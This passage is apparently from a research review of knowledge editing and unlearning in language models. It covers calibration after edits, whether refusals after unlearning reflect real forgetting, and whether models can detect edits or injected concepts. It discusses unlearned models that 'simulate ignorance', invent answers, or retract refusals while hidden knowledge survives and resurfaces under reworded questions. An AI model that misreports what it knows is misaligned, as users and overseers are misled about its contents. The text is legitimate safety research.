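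Variability rose in every tested combination of model, method and dataset. Locate-and-edit methods raised it by 12% to 86%. AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B caused increases of 24% to 49%, depending on the dataset. IKE also raised variability, by 16% to 79%, so the effect doesn't require a change to the weights.

In one of their examples, after an edit about whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams, the model wrote that his teammate Stephen Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still received full marks for specificity, a standard score, because that score typically depends on the first token of an answer and the mistake came later.

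To check the measure, human judges scored answers to 20 main questions and related ones. Their average scores fell by about 12% after AlphaEdit, 18% after MEMIT and 22% after ROME, while variability rose by 35%, 43% and 54%, respectively. The methods rank in the same order on both, but three methods are too few to establish a relationship.

### Confidence on facts nobody edited

Calibration can also suffer on facts that were never edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing*, studied how models choose between their own knowledge and a document. Anand made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts that the unedited model knew well and that shared no subject with any edit.

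For each fact, Anand's prompt included a passage that agreed with the model's answer, gave a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. He used token probabilities to calculate the log odds of the passage's answer against the remembered one. The further this value is from zero, the more strongly the model favours one answer. He ranked decisions by distance from zero to compute the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

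| After 1,000 edits | MMLU score | Perplexity | Change in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | +0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | +0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | +0.102 |

The "gentle" LoRA, a finetune with cautious settings, did not change the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. But it raised the AURC about twenty times as much as random noise of matched size did. Error on the model's most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, while overall error rose far less. A system that lets a model answer alone only when it is confident would rely on those decisions.

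The two editing methods pushed the model in opposite directions. It typically favored its own answer more after the gentle LoRA and the passage more after MEMIT. Both methods narrowed the spread of log-odds, by about 36% to 38% on false passages, so the model distinguished less sharply between cases in which it should rely on its memory and cases in which it should not. The order of the log-odds must also have changed, because shrinking them all by the same factor would have left the AURC unchanged.

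Anand used several controls to rule out other causes:

- Running the whole evaluation without an edit reproduced the original results, so the procedure itself doesn't create the effect.
- Random noise at five strengths showed how much harm general damage does. Noise strong enough to cut the MMLU score to 0.3725 raised the AURC by 0.088, less than MEMIT did with the score at 0.6050.
- Training each edit towards another fact's answer tested whether the content of the edits mattered. For a more aggressive LoRA, these scrambled edits narrowed the spread as much as the real ones after 100 edits, so Anand treats that result as a side effect of finetuning.

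MEMIT is stronger evidence than the gentle LoRA that an edit can do harm beyond ordinary damage, because it had nearly the same effect on the AURC while barely raising perplexity. The LoRA spared the exam score but tripled perplexity. Noise that brought perplexity to a similar level (25.97) raised the AURC by 0.088, not far below the LoRA's 0.107. Whether the LoRA did harm beyond ordinary damage therefore depends on whether the noise is matched to it on exam score or on perplexity.

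Anand states further limits. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the LoRA's effect varied more than threefold (0.047 to 0.149) when he changed only the order of the edits. He also tested the models with a real document search that returned a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA and to 45.4% after MEMIT, but documents rarely conflict so completely in practice. The log-odds can indicate that a model's confidence has become unreliable, but after MEMIT they were poor at predicting which individual facts would fail.

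AlphaEdit fared worst, dropping to chance on MMLU even though its edits still registered as fully successful. Suresh and Hariharan, by contrast, reported stable scores up to 3,000 edits. Anand used fewer text samples than the published setting to estimate which directions to protect, which may partly explain the difference.

### Editing the probability on purpose

If low probability after an edit is a side effect, an editing method could instead target the probability directly. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions with several acceptable answers. The method, SoftEdit, changes the model so that the model's probability for each answer matches the share of people who gave that answer. It stores a small weight change for each edited question and applies it only when a new question is close enough in meaning to the edited one.

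One test scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's probabilities matched the share of people who gave each answer to everyday questions with many acceptable answers. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.04. A version of AlphaEdit adapted to match these shares raised the score to 0.38, and SoftEdit raised it to 0.95. SoftEdit's score fell to 0.72 on reworded questions and to 0.47 on closely related questions that people had answered differently.

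Calibration here means agreement with human votes, not with accuracy. But the result shows that an editor can set token probabilities deliberately, rather than only making one answer the most likely. Qiu and colleagues did not ask the models how sure they were, and there is reason to doubt that the models' answers would have changed. SoftEdit alters only the last step, which turns the model's final activations into word probabilities. Stated confidence seems to depend on the activations before that step, which stay the same.

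### What does stated confidence draw on?

Research on whether language models know what they know often starts from work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that two of their measures are still in use. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, and P(IK) is the probability it gives to knowing the answer. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), the models in the 2022 work were more confident in correct answers, but their self-assessment was imperfect.

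Newer models can also act on such a signal. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which a model could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The correlation between that choice and whether the model had answered correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. Even this correlation may overstate self-knowledge, because a model can estimate difficulty from cues such as the length of the question.

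Stated confidence is less dependable. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.04 between untrained models' stated confidence and their accuracy. After training, a linear probe on the activations gave confidence estimates that correlated with accuracy at 0.73. This suggests that the models either had information about their accuracy before training or could learn it.

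Other studies have found that the words convey something else:

- **How famous the subject is.** Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, had eight models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on questions accompanied by a contradicting document. They tended to say 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure ones, the correlation with whether the model had known the specific fact was only 0.134.
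- **Whether the model will stand by its answer.** Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found in four models that stated confidence predicted a later choice to commit or abstain much better than it predicted being right. Calibrated token probabilities stayed closer to correctness.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism behind stated confidence. The experiments mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model's stated confidence was fairly informative. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the right one about 71% of the time, compared with 75% for token probability.

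The experiment tested whether the model works out its confidence only when asked or already has an estimate beforehand. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. The model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has not yet processed the request.

Adding a "high confidence" direction to the activations at that line break, around layers 21 to 25, raised the stated rating, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Blocking attention from the rating position to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the rating position to the line break changed the rating in about 21%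 of cases, roughly twice the control's rate. So the model seems to compute an estimate right after answering and retrieve it when it has to state one.

Token probability accounts for only a small part of that estimate. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the answer's first word did not change the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately judges how well the answer fits the question. This agrees with *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that confidence was modestly better calibrated when stated after answering than before.

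### What should an edited model say?

If this mechanism also operates after an edit, raising the probability of "Rome" won't by itself raise the model's stated confidence in "Rome". The stated confidence depends on what information the model uses to judge its answer after giving it, and several outcomes are plausible.

When the model judges how confident it is in its answer, it might use the same stored fact that the edit changed. "Rome" would then seem a good fit, and the model would say it is sure. But if Xie and colleagues are right that attention heads in later layers still hold the old answer, the model might use those instead, and so write "Rome" but rate it as unlikely. Its low stated confidence would misreport the high token probability, though it would still be a useful warning to an overseer.

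The model's reported confidence might also depend more on the subject's fame than on either of these, in which case it would not track the edit. The Eiffel Tower is as well known after the edit as before, so the rating would stay at 5 out of 5 even if the edit had left "Rome" with a probability of 60%. For an obscure asteroid, the rating would stay at 3, however strongly the edit had fixed the new answer.

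Models seem more likely to state high confidence in facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained kept most of their implanted beliefs when challenged, and Kumaran's result links stated confidence to whether a model will keep an answer. By the same reasoning, stated confidence should be lower after edits that produce only surface compliance.

Existing work on edited models is related to these questions but doesn't answer them. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) aims to enhance "confidence on edited facts", but measures it by the scores and ranks of output tokens. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) defines a failure called epistemic dissonance, in which an edited model asserts the new fact, then contradicts itself and doesn't return to the new fact. This expresses doubt in words but doesn't state how sure the model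 is.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, and a suitable prompt already exists. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model is given a question and its own earlier answer, and picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A researcher could use this prompt before and after editing facts about famous and obscure subjects, and record the token probability of each answer. If stated confidence follows the probability within each group, the report tracks the edit. If it stays at one level for famous subjects and another for obscure ones, the model is rating the subject rather than its current answer about that subject.

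## After unlearning, does "I don't know" mean the knowledge is gone?

An edit replaces a model's old answer with a new one. Unlearning is meant to remove the old answer without replacing it, so a model that has forgotten about Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew over heart risks, should say that it doesn't know what Vioxx is. That knowledge report would be true if the model no longer holds an answer it can produce. But a model can learn to say "I don't know" while keeping the knowledge, and one that has forgotten something may not report it.

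### Three ways to make a model forget

The most direct method is refusal training, in which developers finetune the model to answer questions about the unwanted topic with replies such as "I don't know." This training makes the refusal more likely, and it makes the old answer less likely only because the two compete.

Other methods push down the probability of the old answer. Gradient ascent does this by running ordinary training in reverse, and it has no natural stopping point. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that minimises

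(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability in a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a setting. As p falls, the loss approaches zero and the push weakens, at a rate that depends on β. Once p is a hundredth of p₀, the push on the answer's log-probability has 2% of its initial strength if β is 1, but still 77% if β is 0.1. The formula doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

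Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on unwanted text. Developers choose a random direction and train the model so that, at a chosen layer, these activations move towards a point in that direction. Later layers then receive noise in place of the content they would normally use. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

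In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich instead replaced details of the Harry Potter books with plausible false ones. This is closer to knowledge editing, because the model ends up with an answer to give rather than "I don't know."

### Kept or lost, admitted or not

Whether the knowledge is still there and whether the model admits ignorance are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Says it doesn't know | Replies in some other way |
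|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge kept** | Refusal training | The model before unlearning |
| **Knowledge lost** | "Honest ignorance" | NPO and RMU, by the usual tests |

The term "honest ignorance" comes from *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which makes it the goal of unlearning. NPO and RMU are in the bottom row because they lower multiple-choice accuracy towards chance, but other evidence, discussed below, suggests that they often belong in the top row.

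Models don't reliably admit ignorance even when they never had the knowledge. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, finetuned a model on invented business contracts but left some of them out. When asked for the date of a contract it had never seen, the model made one up. In an example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), the gold-standard model used for comparison answered a question about an invented author with meaningless repetition. These are single examples, but they show that lacking a fact isn't enough to make a model say it doesn't know. The model has to be taught to say so, and its answer may then depend on that teaching instead of on what it knows.

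### How often do unlearned models admit ignorance?

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods, mainly on Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023. The methods were meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, as covered by a benchmark called WMDP. The researchers asked about 1,200 questions and counted how often the model refused to answer or said it was uncertain. After each refusal they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?", and told the model to reply only yes or no.

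| Zephyr-7B | Refuses, % of questions | Refuses and stands by it, % of questions | Refusals that last, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9 | 1.5 | 83 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 14 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 | 41 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 75 |

RMU did not make the model any more likely to admit ignorance. When asked about Vioxx, it invented a description. Refusal training on top of RMU produced many refusals, but the model stood by fewer than half of them. (ReVa is the remedy that Gu and colleagues propose, described below.)

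Refusal training without RMU can make a model's report of its own knowledge false. In a second model, with 8 billion weights, it raised the refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where chance is 25%, fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%.

These figures measure refusals, though, and a model can refuse without claiming ignorance. The program that detects refusals searches for phrases such as "I don't know", but also for "unable to answer" and "sorry". The stock replies used in refusal training included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which isn't a claim about what the model knows. A model that has just given this reply could truthfully answer "no" when asked if it is sure it doesn't know, and the test would count that as reversing the refusal. Some of the fall from 63.4% to 26.2% may therefore not be inconsistency.

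The follow-up question can also produce errors in the other direction. "Yes" counts as standing by the refusal, so a model that habitually says yes would look stable. It's unclear from the published rules how the test scored a bare "No.", because they also apply the refusal detector to the second reply, and the detector lists "No." as a refusal.

### An option that says "I don't know"

A multiple-choice test avoids some of these problems. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", and counted how often the model chose it. Then they replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California", and counted again. A model that chooses the option because of its meaning should choose it much less often after the swap.

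NPO looked very good at first only because it had made the second model prefer the last option, where the extra option always appeared. The model chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of questions, and it chose the sentence about California on 71.1% when that was the extra option instead.

Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options on Zephyr-7B. With five options, random choice would pick each one 20% of the time.

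| Options shuffled | Chooses "I don't know", % | Chooses the irrelevant sentence, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Refusal training | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| NPO | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| RMU | 18.3 | 15.5 |

If this test used about as many questions as the other one, NPO's gap of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. The gap was widest before unlearning, when the model chose "I don't know" more than twice as often as the irrelevant sentence.

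NPO's result is weak evidence about self-knowledge because the method ruined the model, whose score for following instructions fell from 99% to 0%. A gradient that shrinks too slowly is a more plausible cause than the one Gu and colleagues give, a training objective that can grow without limit. Gradient ascent has such an objective, but NPO's loss can't fall below zero. RMU's result is more informative because that model still followed instructions 98.4% of the time. It could seldom pick the right answer, yet it had little preference for the option of saying it didn't know.

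### ReVa: moving activations towards refusal

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) starts from a model that has already been through RMU. Gu and colleagues instruct that model to admit uncertainty and give it 20 questions nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith born in Springfield in 1990. They record the activations at the last token before each reply and average them to get one refusal vector per layer.

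They then trained the model on biology text again, much as in RMU, but with the refusal vector as the target instead of a random one. Changing one weight matrix in layer 18 worked best. ReVa took about six minutes on two GPUs, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training.

As the earlier table shows, after ReVa the model refused about as often as after refusal training, but it maintained its refusals much more. In a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, refusals fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth, a drop that a habit of saying yes can't explain. So ReVa makes refusals last longer, but most are still gone by the fifth round.

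### Self-knowledge or steadier refusal?

ReVa's design suggests that it makes the model refuse whenever the topic is hazardous biology, rather than detect that it lacks an answer. Its training moves activations on all the biology text towards the same point, whether or not the model could still answer questions about a given passage. The refusal vector is also an average over the 20 prompts, not a difference between questions the model can and can't answer, so it includes anything else the prompts share, such as the instruction to admit uncertainty.

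The multiple-choice results support the same conclusion. With the extra option listed last, the layer-18 version of ReVa chose "I don't know" on 3.2% of questions and the irrelevant sentence on 3.5%. If the model had learned that it lacked the answers, it should have chosen "I don't know" more often than the irrelevant sentence. Another table in the same paper gives 7.2% for "I don't know", still below RMU's 8.8%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that ReVa remains weak on multiple-choice questions.

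LUNAR, an earlier method of the same kind, allows a more direct comparison. Shen and colleagues took its target activations either from questions about made-up things, which the model can't answer, or from harmful requests, which it refuses to answer. Both versions removed the old answers completely. Their replies were about equally close to a set of ideal refusals, scoring 0.65 and 0.69 in Llama2-7B and 0.71 and 0.67 in Gemma-7B. Shen and colleagues chose the layer partly so that replies would give the right reason, which may have made the two versions more alike. Still, the model made equally good statements of inability when the target activations came from refusing harmful requests, which has nothing to do with ignorance.

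The direction can also bring out behaviour unrelated to knowledge. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn hazardous knowledge by moving its activations towards a direction for positive sentiment. The model then labelled 44.9% of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13.3% before unlearning. With a random direction, the figure was 16.8%. The extra positive labels are not evidence that the model found merits in the films, and similarly, a refusal from a model steered towards refusal doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks the knowledge.

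When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa without first using RMU, the model refused only 2.4% of questions and its accuracy stayed at 64.7%. The training apparently had hardly any effect on the model, so it couldn't have produced refusals, whether or not they depended on the knowledge being gone. The low refusal rate is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, although it is what one would expect if the model refused only when it lacked the knowledge.

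Chen and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations. They trained models that take both images and text to unlearn facts about invented people. Their method lowers the probability of the answer and, separately, trains the model to imitate the output of a copy of itself that has been told the information is unavailable. They tested the complete method and versions with one part removed.

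| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy when it must choose an answer, % | Quality of its refusals, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 15.8 | 4.42 |
| Without lowering the answer's probability | 50.0 | 4.10 |
| Without refusal training | 58.3 | 1.09 |

The model that still chose the right answer half the time was almost as good at answering "I don't know" as the one that scored 15.8%. In this experiment, the knowledge report changed with the refusal training rather than with the knowledge, so it does not meet the definition of tracking. The table also shows that the effects of the two parts are less separate than Chen and colleagues intended. Training only to lower the answer's probability left accuracy near its original 61.7%, and only the combination brought it down.

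A decisive control would vary what the model knows within a single topic, which neither experiment does. After unlearning, researchers could teach the model a few harmless, invented facts in the same field, such as where a fictional bacterium lives, without mentioning refusal. They would then ask about those facts, the removed facts, and fictional things outside biology that the model never learned. A model with self-knowledge would answer the first group and admit ignorance on the other two, whereas a model that had only become more consistent at refusing would refuse everything about biology, including what it had just learned, and might guess on the questions outside biology. The extra training could also restore removed facts, so researchers would need to check that those were still missing.

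### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

If the knowledge is still there, teaching a model to say "I don't know" makes its reports about its own knowledge less accurate. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from suppression, where the model stops giving the answer under ordinary prompts, to true forgetting, where its outputs and activations match those of a model trained without the data. *SoK* (2025) places gradient ascent near the suppression end. It concludes that a model unlearned this way learns to recognise the unwanted data and "simulates ignorance".

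Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's activations can contain a great deal of information about a fact even when its outputs contain none. In its last step, a model turns its activations into a score for each token, and the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2 and 0 give 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 7 and 5. Information stored in an activation direction that raises all scores equally therefore has no effect on what the model writes at that point.

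The proof shows only that this can happen. In experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that content targeted for removal could still be read from the activations after NPO, RMU and other methods, often when the outputs showed no sign of it. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous biology (31.2%, against 42.5% for NPO), but more of the content remained readable. Low accuracy is the main evidence that RMU removes knowledge, so this result weakens the case for placing RMU in the bottom row.

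A model that gives a removed fact after unlearning may just be guessing well, so it helps to compare it with a model that never learned the fact. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made this comparison for nine small language models. They taught each model invented facts, some to keep and some to remove, and trained a twin on the same material without the facts to remove. Of the models unlearned with NPO, gradient ascent or a related method, 77% to 87% still held removed facts when tested with new wording. Models that passed a common test of unlearning assigned the removed facts about 17 times the probability expected if they had never learned them.

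Passing a stricter test didn't prove that a model had forgotten either. Among the models in which Yang and Yeung's test found no remaining knowledge, only 28% were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts. It is therefore hard to confirm forgetting with such a test, though it can still detect knowledge that remains.

Differently worded questions also bring knowledge back in larger models and on real facts. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. After RMU, the model revealed 8% of them when asked directly, but it revealed each of the 25 in response to at least one of the questions. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that how entangled a fact is with others helps predict whether it survives unlearning.

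If a fact survives only in activations that never affect the output, the model can't produce it, so "I don't know" is true in the sense used here, even though the information is still in the network. But "I don't know" is false if the model gives the fact when a user words the question differently.

Refusal and forgetting can nevertheless go together. Peleg and colleagues introduced JensUn++, which trains a model to reply that it can't verify the information, even partway through the old answer. After they used it to remove four topics in turn, the Llama model revealed 3% of the facts in response to at least one of their questions and never replied with gibberish. With NPO, it revealed 29%, and about a quarter of its replies were gibberish. But JensUn++ trains the model to refuse as well as to forget, so even here the topic may be triggering the refusal.

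In the larger model that Chen and colleagues tested, unlearning reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 5.0% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 60.8% to 40.0% on a separate test set. A model like this can seem honest in claiming ignorance on one set of questions and still answer many questions correctly on another.

### Is "dishonest" the right word?

Gu and colleagues call an unlearned model dishonest if it confidently reproduces removed knowledge, invents something in its place, or admits ignorance and then takes it back. This is a sensible standard for developers, because each of these behaviors misleads users, but it is more doubtful as a description of the model. People usually call a speaker dishonest for saying something they believe to be false, or for trying to mislead. A model that has really lost what it knew about Vioxx and makes up a description is not concealing anything.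 Chen and colleagues' term, "confabulation", fits better, because in medicine it means filling gaps in memory with false details without intending to deceive.

A model with no truth to hide would still be dishonest if it registered its own ignorance and answered confidently anyway. Kumaran and colleagues found that an unedited model forms an estimate of its confidence right after answering. It is unknown whether that estimate survives unlearning, and RMU may scramble it along with everything else. Researchers could look for it in a model that is inventing answers. If the estimate is low while the answer sounds certain, "dishonest" is a fair word. If the estimate is high or absent, the model is mistaken about what it knows.

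If a model says "I don't know" but can still choose the right answer 70% of the time, its statement about itself is false, because it still has the information. A count of refusals would treat that statement as a point in the model's favor. Gu and colleagues catch such cases by checking accuracy alongside refusals. Even then, the model may have learned "I don't know" only as the reply to a certain topic. In that case, the reply works like "I can't discuss that" and isn't a report of what the model knows.

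## Can a model tell, unaided, that it has been changed?

A model needs more to report that it has been changed than to say "I don't know." Its report can be right by more than luck only if the edit left a trace that the model can use in its answer. A model reports a change unaided if nobody has trained it to make such reports.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a model can tell, unaided, that it has been changed, though such a test would be easy to set up. A researcher would change some facts with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit or synthetic document finetuning (SDF), then ask the model whether anyone had altered each of those facts, and ask the same about facts nobody had touched. Slocum and colleagues came closest when they told models that someone had just finetuned them on something false. But the models then already knew they had been changed, and the researchers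 measured whether each model kept its implanted belief without asking it to pick that belief out from others. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from classifiers that look for edits from the outside, and from models whose behaviour or activations researchers changed in other ways.

### The trace an edit leaves

A model can tell that a fact has been edited only if edited facts differ from ordinary ones inside the model. Youssef and colleagues looked for such a difference in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL (*Has this Fact been Edited?*, 2024). They made 1,000 edits with each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND, and MALMEN, a relative of MEND designed for many edits at once. They kept only the edits that still worked when they reworded the prompt.

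For each fact, the researchers recorded the last layer's activations at the end of the reworded prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained an AdaBoost classifier, which combines many simple decision rules, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts and tested it on others. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that were flagged. On the unedited models, which had no edits to detect, the classifier scored about 50, as random guessing would.

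| F1 score | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

ROME's edits were the easiest to detect. Youssef and colleagues' explanation is that ROME and MEMIT make the model very confident of the edited answers without affecting other facts, while MEND also raises the probabilities for unedited facts. Token probabilities alone detected ROME edits with scores of 89 to 96. Their higher score than the full set of features for MEND in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact (73.0 against 53.6) may not mean better detection, because the classifier using only probabilities flagged about three-quarters of the facts, and flagging every fact scores 67 when half are edited.

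The classifiers also worked on related models. One trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL scored 95 on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version. When the researchers switched the dataset as well, scores ranged from 83 to 91 for ROME and from 70 to 77 for MEMIT. MALMEN was the exception, with classifiers trained on its zsRE edits scoring only 26 and 7 on CounterFact.

These results are limited as evidence about self-knowledge. The classifiers learned from labelled examples of edited facts, which a model does not have for its own edits, and the researchers always knew which editing method they were looking for. If high probability is the main cue, a classifier might mistake a fact the model knows very well for an edited one. The researchers also did not test finetuning. For SDF, the nearest equivalent is the adversarial probes that Slocum and colleagues trained, which detected most implanted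 falsehoods but none about events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

An edit often leaves another trace, because the old answer remains in the model. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a reusable signal that steers an edited model back towards its earlier answer when added to the prompt. Without changing the weights, the signal recovered the earlier answer for 80.07% of edited facts not used to train it, across three models and five editing methods. A model that can still produce both the old and new answers could in principle detect the conflict between them.

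If a model denies a ROME edit, the edit probably still left a detectable difference, since a small classifier can pick it up after being trained on 126 examples. That doesn't show whether the model itself uses the difference when someone asks about the edit.

### Predicting new behaviour after retraining

The best evidence that self-reports can follow a change in weights comes from Binder and colleagues. They asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts the models had not been asked to answer. GPT-4o did poorly at first, with 32.6% accuracy. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy to 49.4% on kinds of prompt left out of that training.

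Binder and colleagues then changed the model's behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to ordinary prompts, such as naming the next country in a list. None of the prompts were about the model itself. The model's answers also changed on prompts outside the new training set, and the researchers again asked it to predict its own behaviour on those prompts. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

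The model had some help, since it had first learned to predict its own behavior. But nobody taught it to update those predictions after the change, and they still moved in the right direction. By the definition of tracking, its reports partly tracked the change.

These predictions did not report a change, though. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself: it works out internally what it would answer, then reads off the second character of that answer. A model that does this uses its current weights every time, so its predictions will follow any change to them, whether or not it registers the change. Similarly, someone who reads a clock after it has been reset will report the new time, even without knowing about the reset. For an edited fact, self-simulation would let the model report the new content accurately but would not help it tell whether "Rome" was always its answer.

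Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, perhaps because a model can't work through a long text internally before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama 3.1 70B, trained to predict this about itself, was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama.

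### Describing a tendency that nobody named

Some models can describe a tendency they gained through finetuning. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. According to Song, Mahowald and Hu, the models could then state what they had learned, with sentences such as "The code I write is insecure".

Song, Mahowald and Hu offer a less impressive explanation. The models' pretraining text may already link unsafe code with remarks about producing dangerous code. Finetuning a model to write unsafe code would then make such remarks more likely too, and the model would describe itself correctly without drawing on any information about itself.

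The accurate reports that Atkinson and colleagues found are much harder to explain this way, because a model could not have learned the randomly drawn preferences of their fictitious characters from text on the internet. The researchers repeated the training on two newer Gemma-4 models and found strong self-reports only in the larger one, which has 31 billion weights. None of these descriptions reports a change, though, since a model that had always had the tendency could truthfully give the same description.

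A single edited fact is probably harder for a model to report than a tendency such as writing insecure code. The tendency shows up across many prompts, and there is already a common way to describe it. Training on it also changes how the model processes many other kinds of text, which can include questions about itself.

ROME's change is much narrower. The question "Has anyone changed any of your knowledge?" doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edited model processes it almost exactly as the original would, and the two should give almost the same answer. A more capable model wouldn't overcome this by examining itself better, because a clean edit shows no sign until someone names the tower.

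### Planting a concept in the activations

Other researchers have tested directly whether a model notices interference, but they changed its activations, which last only for the prompt being processed, rather than its weights. Their method, called concept injection, comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Lindsey computed a vector for a concept such as "bread" by recording a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector to its activations on some trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that had already started talking about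 bread could infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, neither it nor any of the other publicly released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals often raised false alarms, and models trained only to predict text performed no better than chance overall. So what a model says depends heavily on the training it receives after learning to predict text.

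The explanation in the prompt also helped considerably. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Claude Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of injection trials, but also in 20% of trials without an injection. Only 2 of the 50 injection replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. An overseer looking for an unknown edit would be in a situation closer to this than to the main experiment.

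Detection rates also vary widely between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected injections 38.2% of the time on average over 500 concepts. It detected 55 of these concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It tended to detect vivid, concrete things such as garlic and scorpions, and missed irony and karma but also pillows and mirrors. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". If detection of edits varied as much from fact to fact, a test on a handful of facts could give almost any result.

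Models also detect an injection more easily than they identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both models detected a substantial share of the injections and raised no false alarms, though there were only 30 control trials for one and 50 for the other. But they often named the wrong concept, and especially often "apple".

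### How does a lasting change differ from a passing one?

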